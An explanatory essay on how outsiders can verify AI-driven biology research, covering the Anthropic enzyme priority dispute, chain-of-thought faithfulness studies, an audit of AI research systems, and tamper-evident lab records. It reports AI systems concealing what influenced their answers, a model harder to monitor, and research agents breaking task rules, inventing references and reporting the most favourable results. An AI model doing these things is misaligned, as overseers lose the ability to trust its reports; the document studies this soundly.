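Anthropic formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026. In September, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the company had opened a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and planned to have Claude control robots for some tasks there. Human scientists did all of the laboratory experiments for the work in dispute, however, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. The laboratory works at the two lowest biosafety levels and handles no pathogens that can infect people.

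The group's first result appeared on 23 September, in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). It concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Some bacteria use them to detect viruses, and biotechnologists use them as tools. The agents searched for unfamiliar ones in public databases of DNA, much of it from microbes in soil and seawater. In 21 hours, about 950 agents found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, looked more closely at about 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the best 20.

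One candidate came from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme was next to a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, also has a row of repeats. Anthropic named the new group array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs.

SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a Czech report, describes the discovery as recorded in the agents' log. A supervising agent sent another agent to examine the stretch of DNA just before the enzyme genes. The second agent loaded it as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and wrote that it was "spectacular" because a row of repeats was visible to the naked eye. The instructions had not mentioned repeats. The agent then counted them, measured the gaps and searched the literature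 for earlier descriptions. The search deserves some credit, since only 38 per cent of the research systems that Ding and colleagues examined reported any method for checking novelty, but it can't find unpublished work.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites the session transcripts as evidence that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA directly. It also reports that signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, respond to repeated DNA. Data from an earlier experiment showed that infected bacteria make large amounts of RNA from the repeats. According to SMARTmania, this RNA peaks fifteen minutes after infection, at 8 per cent of all the RNA copied from the virus's DNA.

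Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. The gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 bases long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and the system lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote that the system might be a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary and said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

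A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times, gives the fullest account. Mestre came across the enzymes, which his group nicknamed "jumbotrons", in 2022. The next year, a company he advised filed a patent that covered them and listed him as a co-inventor. Over three years he used Claude for coding, writing and administration, and gave it drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about jumbotrons. He says the group had found the array of RNA genes and the partner protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement.

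Mestre suspects, but does not claim to know, that Anthropic used his work. First, jumbotrons are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence, so he doubts that the agents could have found them so quickly. Second, Claude had looked at the same 2022 experiment on infected bacteria that his group had analysed and discussed with Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biologists had no access to such transcripts.

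### Which records could settle it

The two accounts are mostly compatible. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) points out that the enzyme was already known, and Anthropic claims the array and the partner protein as new. Mestre's group may have found both first, but Anthropic was the first to publish them. The New York Times reviewed Slack messages, figures and other material that seemed to confirm Claude's extensive role in Mestre's research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he had been talking with Mestre about these systems "for years". This is good evidence that Mestre knew about the enzymes early, but it does not show that his work reached Anthropic's agents. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that it did.

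Neither of Mestre's reasons for suspicion is strong without more information. If few public experiments have measured RNA during infection by a jumbo phage, anyone who asked this question would use the same data. Mestre himself said that "coincidences happen" and that people in his field do similar things. His other reason, that the RNA genes are hard to spot, is more puzzling because the agent's log describes the repeats as obvious. Both descriptions could be accurate if the genes are hard to find by searching whole genomes but easy to see when looking at the right few thousand bases.

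That makes the supervising agent's decision to inspect that stretch of DNA especially important. If the agents inspected the DNA beside hundreds of candidates, the find looks like the product of a broad search, but prior knowledge becomes a more plausible explanation if they went straight to this one for no stated reason. Outsiders could tell which happened from the complete logs, but the scientists had not even described their exact prompts when the dispute began.

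| Record | Who has it | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and supplied files, including five example enzymes | Anthropic | Whether people steered the agents towards phages or repeats | What the model had learned in training |
| Complete session logs | Anthropic | Why an agent inspected that DNA, and every source it opened | What the model had learned in training |
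| Training data for Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Whether it included Mestre's drafts or conversations | Whether they affected the search |
| Mestre's conversations and account settings | Mestre and Anthropic | What he shared, when, and on what terms | Whether anyone used it |
| Dated notebooks, drafts and messages | Mestre's group | What the group knew, and when | Whether Claude's find was independent |
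| The 2023 patent application | Patent offices | What was already public | Whether Claude had read it |

The account settings matter because Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 so that it could train models on conversations when users allowed it. Its statement about Claude and user transcripts doesn't mention this exception, so an examiner would want to check whether the statement is consistent with the terms. The patent matters because the application was probably public by 2025, since patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing. Even if Mythos 5's training data turned out to include information about the enzymes, that information might have come from a public document.

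Neither side can reasonably publish everything, because Mestre's drafts are unpublished and the training data are confidential and enormous. An independent examiner could inspect both under a confidentiality agreement and search the training data for distinctive sentences from the drafts. Searching for "Jumbotron" near "reverse transcriptase" would be useful, since "Jumbotron" on its own usually means a giant stadium screen. The examiner could also give Mythos 5 the beginnings of sentences from the drafts and see whether it completed them. Accurately completing unusual wording would be strong evidence that the model had trained on the text. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it had not, because models can learn an idea from a text without being able to reproduce the text.

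Another experiment would test whether Claude needed help. Researchers could plant artificial repeat arrays, of a kind that nobody has described, beside ordinary genes in a copy of the database and run the agents again with the original prompts. If Claude noticed most of them, that would weaken Mestre's argument from speed by showing that Claude could have made the discovery alone, though not that it did.

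Anthropic has released much more for another project. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) came with the long prompt, the computer models of the designs and the experimental data. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 proteins that Claude had designed to attach to particular targets, and 354 of them did. Anthropic took two of the targets from a recent competition to reduce the chance that Claude would draw on recorded successes. The enzyme prompts are presumably no harder to release, and they would at least show how much direction "high-level" meant.

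### A second overlap in November

In early November, Anthropic announced another result from the biology group, this one about vaults, which are hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures found by the thousand in human cells. Biologists discovered vaults in 1986 and still don't know their purpose. Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in bacteria, in single-celled organisms called archaea, and in viruses that infect bacteria. The scientists then put 44 of the genes into *E. coli*. Fifteen produced protein that they could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), a Hungarian account of a report in Science.

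Outside biologists found the experiments more impressive than the search. Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas told Science that earlier research had already pointed to vault proteins in bacteria and their viruses, and that the advance was showing the particles forming. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, said it was hard to separate what Claude contributed from what the company's money did. Credit for the GPT-5 study at Ginkgo is similarly uncertain. The study is still a preprint, but any laboratory that makes proteins in *E. coli* could test its result without knowing where the idea came from.

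Mestre said that he had been using Claude to write a program that modelled how similar proteins assemble into bacterial and viral vaults. He called the overlap suspicious. Anthropic again denied that his work had influenced its own, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

A second overlap with the same person is more striking than the first, by an amount that depends on how many people work in the area. Suppose 5,000 groups have shared unpublished work with Claude, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlapping with any given Anthropic result. About five groups would overlap with the enzyme result by coincidence, but the chance that any group would overlap with both results is only about 1 in 200. A group that studies the proteins of bacteria and their viruses is far more likely than average to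 overlap. If ten such groups each had a 1 in 10 chance per result, the probability of at least one double overlap would be about 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the real ones. The second overlap therefore seems a good reason to examine the records, but not enough to reach a conclusion without them.

### What a member of the public could have checked

Anyone could have read both articles on A-Lab for free and looked at the fits. Each graph shows the measured pattern, the calculated one and usually the difference between them. A reader with no training in chemistry can see when a tall measured peak has no matching peak in the calculated pattern. Most people would have needed Leeman and colleagues' critique to judge whether two metals were disordered. Nature attaches corrections to an article's web page, which is worth checking before quoting the figure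 of 41.

A reader with access to a Kosmos report could pick ten statements at random and follow the links. At the published accuracy, the reader can expect about two of the ten to be wrong, and all ten would be right only about one time in ten. Someone without a scientific background can often tell whether a linked paper contains the stated number. Checking the main conclusion takes a specialist, and the most useful question is what else could explain the result.

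The public could see in the preprint on the enzymes that the system's function was unknown, which was reason enough to doubt talk of a new gene-editing tool. The viral DNA came from public databases, so a patient amateur could have found and counted the repeats with free software. People could also have searched for earlier papers and patents, but they could not have checked whether Mestre's drafts had influenced Claude. The New York Times has examined some of Mestre's evidence, but no outsider appears to have reported a comparable examination of Anthropic's complete logs or training data.

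## What an AI's explanation of its experiment can show

Suppose that a language model designing recipes for cell-free protein synthesis writes this in its notebook, much as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo: "Added spermidine to half of the recipes. Low-magnesium recipes did badly on the last plate, and spermidine can do some of magnesium's work in stabilising ribosomes." (The entry is invented. Ribosomes are the structures that build proteins.)

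This short entry makes three claims, one each about biochemistry, the model and the laboratory, and each needs its own evidence. A reader who finds the biochemistry convincing may accept the other two claims as well.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Spermidine can partly replace magnesium | Published biochemistry, or the same recipes run with and without spermidine at several magnesium levels | The model's confidence |
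| This reason led the model to choose spermidine | A change in its choices when someone alters the magnesium results and nothing else | A biochemist's agreement with the reason |
| Half of the recipes received spermidine | Weights, or a chemical measurement of some wells | The notebook entry |

Another language model's approval is weak evidence that the biochemistry is correct. According to Ding and colleagues, the developers of ChemCrow, an early AI agent for chemistry, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it acted as its own evaluator.

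An investigator could test whether the stated reason drove the choice by giving the model its original data 20 times, then giving it 20 altered copies in which the low-magnesium recipes did as well as the others. Suppose the model adds spermidine in 18 of the runs with the original data. If it also does so in 17 of the runs with the altered data, the magnesium results probably had little to do with the choice, but if it does so in only four, they mattered a great deal. The test needs the model's complete input and the same version of the model, so a laboratory that saves only the notebook entry can't run it later.

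The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer system in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Any of them can exist without the others. For example, cosmologists compared two standard software packages that were supposed to calculate the same thing and found unnoticed coding errors. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can corrupt stored data even when the algorithm and the code are both correct.

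Automated biology has the same kinds of failure. In GPT-5's unit error at Ginkgo, the plan was sound but the code was wrong. A blocked pipette tip is a failure of one run, if Creel's term for computers can also apply to lab equipment. Large neural networks have a different problem. Someone with a full copy of the network can trace every calculation, but as Creel points out, this does not reveal what rule the network has learned. A notebook entry seems to supply that rule in plain English, so it matters whether such entries are true.

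### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not accurately record how the model reached its answer, but *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI treated it as a way of interpreting the model.

Researchers usually can't observe what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

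In the best-known study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) planted six types of hint in questions from two standard tests of knowledge. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful explanations also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so detail is not a sign of honesty. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reported unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hints.

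Those models are now old. Young tested 12 openly available models with the same six types of hint, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of scoring the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

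Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A laboratory notebook entry is closer to a final answer, since the model writes it for someone else to read. A laboratory that keeps the entry but discards the reasoning may therefore lose the record that is more likely to show what influenced the model.

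AI agents in a laboratory get most of their information from instruments, databases and literature searches, and this seems to make matters worse. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 openly available models questions that called for a judgement, along with clues to the user's outlook, such as political leanings. The clue came either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. The researchers then counted how often a model's answer followed the clue without its reasoning stating the decision to do so:

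silent share = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

The silent share is the percentage of all answers that follow the clue without disclosing it. If half of the answers follow the clue and 40 per cent of those disclose it, the silent share is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. For all 15 models, it was higher when the clue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. Among answers that followed the clue, the share that stated the decision to do so was between 8 and 77 percentage points lower for clues from tools. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, although for Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because it became less open about clues in the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues did not test laboratory data, but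 an agent that reads a rival's preprint through a search tool and then credits its own analysis would make the same omission.

### The case for listening anyway

An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, because no short text can list everything that affects a calculation spread across a huge network. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Given more computation when answering, models mentioned the hints up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings.

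This is a fair objection to calling every omission deceptive. But it is less reassuring to someone who wants to know why a model chose a reagent, because the explanation may omit the factor that determined the choice.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's decision about a slightly different patient, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

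gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, errors fall from 30 to 21 per cent, which is a gain of 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ran from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. So the explanations contained information about how the models decide. But between 5 and 15 per cent of them were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong.

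The method would suit a laboratory. A biochemist could read the spermidine entry, predict what the model would do if magnesium had made no difference on a plate, and then test that prediction. If reading the notebook's entries repeatedly improved such predictions, the biochemist would have reason to place some trust in it, but only for choices of that kind.

A lower standard may be enough for spotting misconduct. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested whether written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. The experiments suggested that it might. METR proposed treating the reasoning as a scratchpad that a model uses for difficult work, not as a story about that work. If the model can't do a task without the scratchpad, important steps have to appear there.

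That argument weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. The accompanying technical document, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) adds that Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks with no written reasoning.

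OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which its staff told the model to avoid detection. The company also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and that the company found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. None of these tests covered why a model chose a reagent. Still, the results make it less safe to assume that a recent model needed its written reasons to reach its decision.

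Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor, although its reasoning remains legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns. The trend is hard to compare across the three companies because they use different tests and none publishes a full set of results on faithfulness.

### When the paper and the code disagree

A model's claim about what it did is easiest to check when the whole experiment runs on a computer, because an auditor can rerun the code. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, reran the code for 75 papers, 15 from each of five AI research systems. The papers covered five problems in computer engineering, such as moving data cheaply between cloud data centres. All five systems used the same language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

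Researchers at Google have a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim in a paper to be traceable to a recorded source. In their audit, they checked whether rerunning the code reproduced the reported score, whether the code broke the rules of the task, whether each reference existed, and whether the described method matched the code.

| System | Scores that came back | Papers whose code broke the rules | References that did not exist | Methods that matched the code |
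|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Rerunning DeepScientist's code nearly always reproduced its published scores, but two-thirds of its papers described a method that the code did not use. A reader who reproduced a score might reasonably have trusted the paper's explanation too, but that explanation was usually wrong.

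The causes were often mundane. The agent that wrote AutoResearchClaw's papers had no access to the logic of the code, so it made up names and descriptions for the algorithms. AI Scientist-v2's writing model received results from every stage and tended to pick the most favorable. One paper reported 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79; the higher number came from a side experiment. Other failures were less serious, such as missing helper files. Meng and colleagues adapted AI Scientist-v2 from a different kind of task, and they advise against comparing its figures for broken rules and matching methods with those of the other systems.

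Google built both the audit and the system that came first in it, so it would be valuable for an outside group to repeat the audit. Language models judged whether methods matched code, and people checked only a sample of those judgements. The researchers disclose ScientistOne's one mismatch, a paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model when the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. But Google's public summary, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), uses the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems wrote.

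The full paper also contains a mismatch. It states that all five systems equalled or beat human experts on all five tasks, but in its results table three of them did worse than the human on the data-transfer task. AI-Researcher's best cost on that task was 734, against 626 for the human. Both errors are of the kind the audit was designed to find, but neither changes its counts.

This kind of audit checks a reported number against a line in a log. For a computing task, the logged run is the whole experiment. In a cell experiment, however, the paper and the log could agree even though a blocked pipette tip had delivered no liquid, and the audit would miss the failure. The links in a Kosmos report have the same limit.

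### A model that recognises the plate

Image-analysis software can fail in ways that an honest explanation and correct code will not reveal. Laboratories train neural networks to tell treated cells from untreated ones in microscope images. But plates also differ because of the day's stain, the age of the cells or the warmth of the microscope lamp, which biologists call batch effects. If these differences correlate with the treatment, the network can learn to recognise the plate instead of the treatment's effect on the cells.

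Suppose a laboratory tests a compound that has no effect, with treated cells on plate 1 and untreated cells on plate 2. By chance, plate 1 took up more stain, so its images have an average brightness of 110, compared with 100 for plate 2. The standard deviation within each plate is 3. A network that learns only to label images brighter than 105 as "treated" will be right about 95 per cent of the time, because 105 is 1.67 standard deviations from each average.

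The usual check is to set aside some images before training and test the network on those. If the laboratory picks them at random from the same two plates, the network scores 95 per cent again, and the useless compound appears to have a strong effect.

| Test of the brightness rule | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Images set aside from plates 1 and 2 | 95% |
| New plates, each half treated and half untreated, in random positions | 50%, the same as guessing |

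The laboratory can prevent this problem by placing treated and untreated wells at random on every plate, so that a plate's brightness no longer predicts the treatment and the network gains nothing by learning it. Software cannot correct the data afterwards if all the treated cells are on one plate and all the untreated cells are on another, because subtracting the difference between plates would also subtract any real effect of the compound.

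The other safeguard is to test the network on whole batches it has never seen, but this can fail on its own if the layout never changes. If the compound always goes in the outer column, where wells dry out faster, the network can learn to recognize drying and will pass the test on every new batch with the same layout. Laboratories therefore need both random positions and unseen batches. They also need several unseen batches, because 10,000 images from two new plates still test only two plates.

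The effect appears in RxRx1, a collection of cell images released by the drug company Recursion. Each image shows cells after one of more than 1,100 genetic treatments, and the images come from 51 batches. In *WILDS*, a 2021 collection of tests by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues that includes RxRx1, a standard network identified the treatment in about 40 per cent of images when its training data included the test batches, and in about 30 per cent when it did not. Random guessing would succeed about one time in a thousand, so the network had learned some biology, but about a quarter of its accuracy did not carry over to new batches.

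An explanation might well fail to reveal that the network relied on extra stain rather than a real change in the cells. A common tool draws a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. If the extra stain is in the cells, the map highlights the cells, just as it would if the network had relied on a change in their shape. A language model with information about the compound could add a convincing account of shrunken nuclei. Heat maps sometimes help, since one that highlights the empty background is an obvious warning.

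### Looking inside models of proteins and genomes

Instead of asking a model for its reasons, researchers can study the numbers inside it. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. It rewrites the model's internal activity, h, as a sum of standard patterns:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each pattern d is called a feature, a is its strength for a given input, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises the total strength of the features, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. Researchers then look at which inputs switch on each feature.

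In *InterPLM*, a 2024 preprint, Elana Simon and James Zou applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer, which matched up to 143 known biological concepts, such as binding sites. By comparison, at most 46 individual neurons per layer clearly matched a concept.

To test these labels, the researchers compared the positions where a feature was active with the notes in Swiss-Prot, a protein database curated by experts. They also had a language model describe a feature from some proteins, then checked whether the description predicted the feature's activity in others. One feature marked a known motif in a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry did not mention it, and another database confirmed that the motif was there. In another test, the researchers turned up a feature for regularly repeated glycine, an amino acid,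 at one position, which made ESM-2 more likely to predict glycine at later positions in the pattern. This test is the most like altering the magnesium data, because it shows that the feature affects the output rather than just accompanying it.

In a 2025 preprint, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues described Evo 2, an Arc Institute model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Working with the company Goodfire, they found features inside the model that respond to the boundaries of coding segments in genes, to elements of protein structure, and to viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. They checked these features against existing annotations and used some to mark out genes in the woolly mammoth genome.

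The viral feature also responded to CRISPR spacers, short pieces of DNA that bacteria have copied from viruses. It might be detecting the spacers' viral origin or just the regular layout of the CRISPR array, where spacers alternate with repeated sequences. Scrambling the letters of the spacers while leaving the repeats unchanged helps distinguish the two. Without such tests, a feature's name is a hypothesis about what the feature detects.

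Most of this validation relies on databases, so it works best for biology that people already know. A feature that matches nothing in Swiss-Prot could be a discovery or an accident of training, and only a laboratory experiment can determine which. The method also requires access to the model's internals. Outsiders have that for ESM-2 and Evo 2, which anyone can download, but not for GPT-5 or Claude. Anthropic reported signals inside Claude Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA, but other researchers could not examine them.

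### Explanation or a tested record

If explanations are this unreliable, one response is to use models that don't need them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation that always agreed with the original model, she argued, could replace it. One that agrees 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. For data consisting of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, a short list of rules often does about as well as a neural network.

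The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view the same year, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation. Evidence that they helped justified these treatments. In London's view, demanding an explanation can do harm, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. In a well-known case that supports him, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, on the sensible theory that these beats led to sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial in the late 1980s found that more of the treated patients died.

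Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can be justified in trusting an opaque computer process if it gives correct results most of the time. They listed four sources of evidence that a process does so: formal checks of the software and its output, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. Paul Humphreys had earlier suggested treating some opaque simulations as black boxes and improving them by trial and error. Creel objects that a record of success is important but not enough, because transparency helps people find errors when they cannot check the answer independently.

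In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues retold in 2015. A readable, rule-based model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. A neural network was more accurate and had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see the pattern by inspecting the network, and testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would have made the error look correct.

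For Rudin's side, this clearly shows what a readable model can reveal. London's side can reply that this was the wrong test, since the hospitals had never measured what happened to asthma patients without intensive care. Both points seem right. Reliability in a test justifies trust only under similar conditions. Someone has to notice when conditions have changed, and a readable model makes that much easier.

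AutoDNA's KRAS test is a repeated task with known answers, so correct results on enough hidden samples could justify trusting it even if nobody understood the software. A search for a new enzyme has no comparable track record, because each discovery is different from the ones before, so an explanation is useful mainly as a source of things to test. Reasoning that is easy to follow can still be wrong. Adam's was about as easy to follow as a robot scientist's can be, but its conclusion about BCY1 was probably wrong.

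## Proposals for records that outsiders can verify

To check a result without relying on an AI's account of it, an outsider needs a record that links the result to everything that produced it, and a way to tell whether anyone has changed that record. Computer scientists have long had methods for both, and several proposals from 2026 would use them in autonomous laboratories.

### One well as a graph

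*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a laboratory result as a chain that runs from a synthesis to a sample, an operation on that sample, a raw file and finally a number. An electronic notebook can store all of these and still lose the links between them. A reader then has to guess from file names and dates which image produced which number.

W3C PROV, a standard published in 2013 by the consortium that sets standards for the web, gives these links a common form. In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as a file or a sample. An activity is something that happened, and an agent is a person or program responsible for it. For well H7, which missed its compound because of a blocked tip, a PROV graph might read as follows, starting from the result:

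- The GR value for H7 (entity) came from a counting run (activity), which used an image of H7 and the counts from untreated wells.
- The image came from an imaging run, which used plate 0412. Microscope M-02 (agent) carried it out.
- The contents of H7 came from a 5 µL transfer, which used the cells already in the well and liquid from tube C-118. Robot R-01 carried it out on behalf of an AI agent, which acted on behalf of J. Ortiz.
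- The liquid in tube C-118 came from a dilution, which used stock lot 7731.

Software can follow the links in either direction. If lot 7731 turns out to be contaminated, a query can list every result that depended on it. PROV already allowed agents to be people or software, and *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends it to language-model agents that steer an experiment.

AI agents write laboratory records about ten times faster than people do, but they tend to name their source files in ordinary sentences. The notebook software in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* therefore gives them structured fields, which turn each mention into a link that a program can check. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an AI research assistant that keeps a log of its actions separate from a notebook of its hypotheses and decisions. The log stores a hash of each file, so the software can flag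 a notebook citation as out of date if the cited file has since changed. An auditor can also compare the assistant's notebook with its logged actions.

To share all this, a laboratory can use RO-Crate, a format for packaging research files with a description that software can read. According to *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025), PROV represents where data came from, while RO-Crate bundles the files and can include PROV links. A crate for plate 0412 might hold the graph, plate map, protocol code, raw images and counting software. A version called Workflow Run RO-Crate describes a single run, and *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) reports that several workflow systems already support it. A cloud laboratory's customer could use a crate to download her records without losing the links between them. But anyone with the crate can still edit its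 files.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, like the checksums described earlier. In a hash chain, each code also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, hᵢ is the code for record i, and ‖ means "followed by". A toy version that can be worked by hand multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the new reading and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0, and the readings are absorbances multiplied by 1,000.

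| Record | Reading | Code | Code if record 2 becomes 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 398 | 170 | 284 |
| 3 | 405 | 675 | 209 |
| 4 | 420 | 345 | 899 |

Suppose a manager changes the second reading from 398 to 512 but doesn't change the codes. An auditor who recalculates them gets 284 for record 2, but the file has 170. If the manager corrects that code, the mismatch moves to record 3, where the stored code is 675 but should now be 209, so hiding the edit means changing every later code too.

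Another reading that gives the same toy code would be easy to find. Real systems mostly use SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one. *Traceable World State* (2026) describes such a log for robots. The software also numbers each record and puts it in a standard format before hashing, because even an extra space would change the code.

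*AuditWeave* (2026) describes a similar log for AI-assisted data work and claims that a single file and a checking routine are enough for a reviewer to detect tampering. This works if someone edits the file carelessly, but an operator who has the whole chain can change record 2, recalculate the codes as 412, 284, 209 and 899, and hand over a file that passes every check. A laptop could recalculate the codes for 36,000 records in about a second. The operator could also delete the latest records, since the shorter chain would still be valid.

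The remedy is to lodge the latest code with an outsider. If a journal had received the code 345 on Friday evening, it could detect the change on Monday, without seeing any of the data, because the chain of four records would end in 899. An operator who lodges a code once a month has up to a month to rewrite new records before lodging the next code, so a busy laboratory might lodge one every hour. This doesn't require a public blockchain. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for a different kind of ledger, suggests that an organisation keep its own signed log and periodically register it with an outside service.

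### Proving one record without showing the rest

To check a hash chain, an auditor needs every record from the last trusted code onward. But a company may be willing to show the auditor the recipe for one well and not those for the other 35,999. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check the record for that one well without seeing the other recipes.

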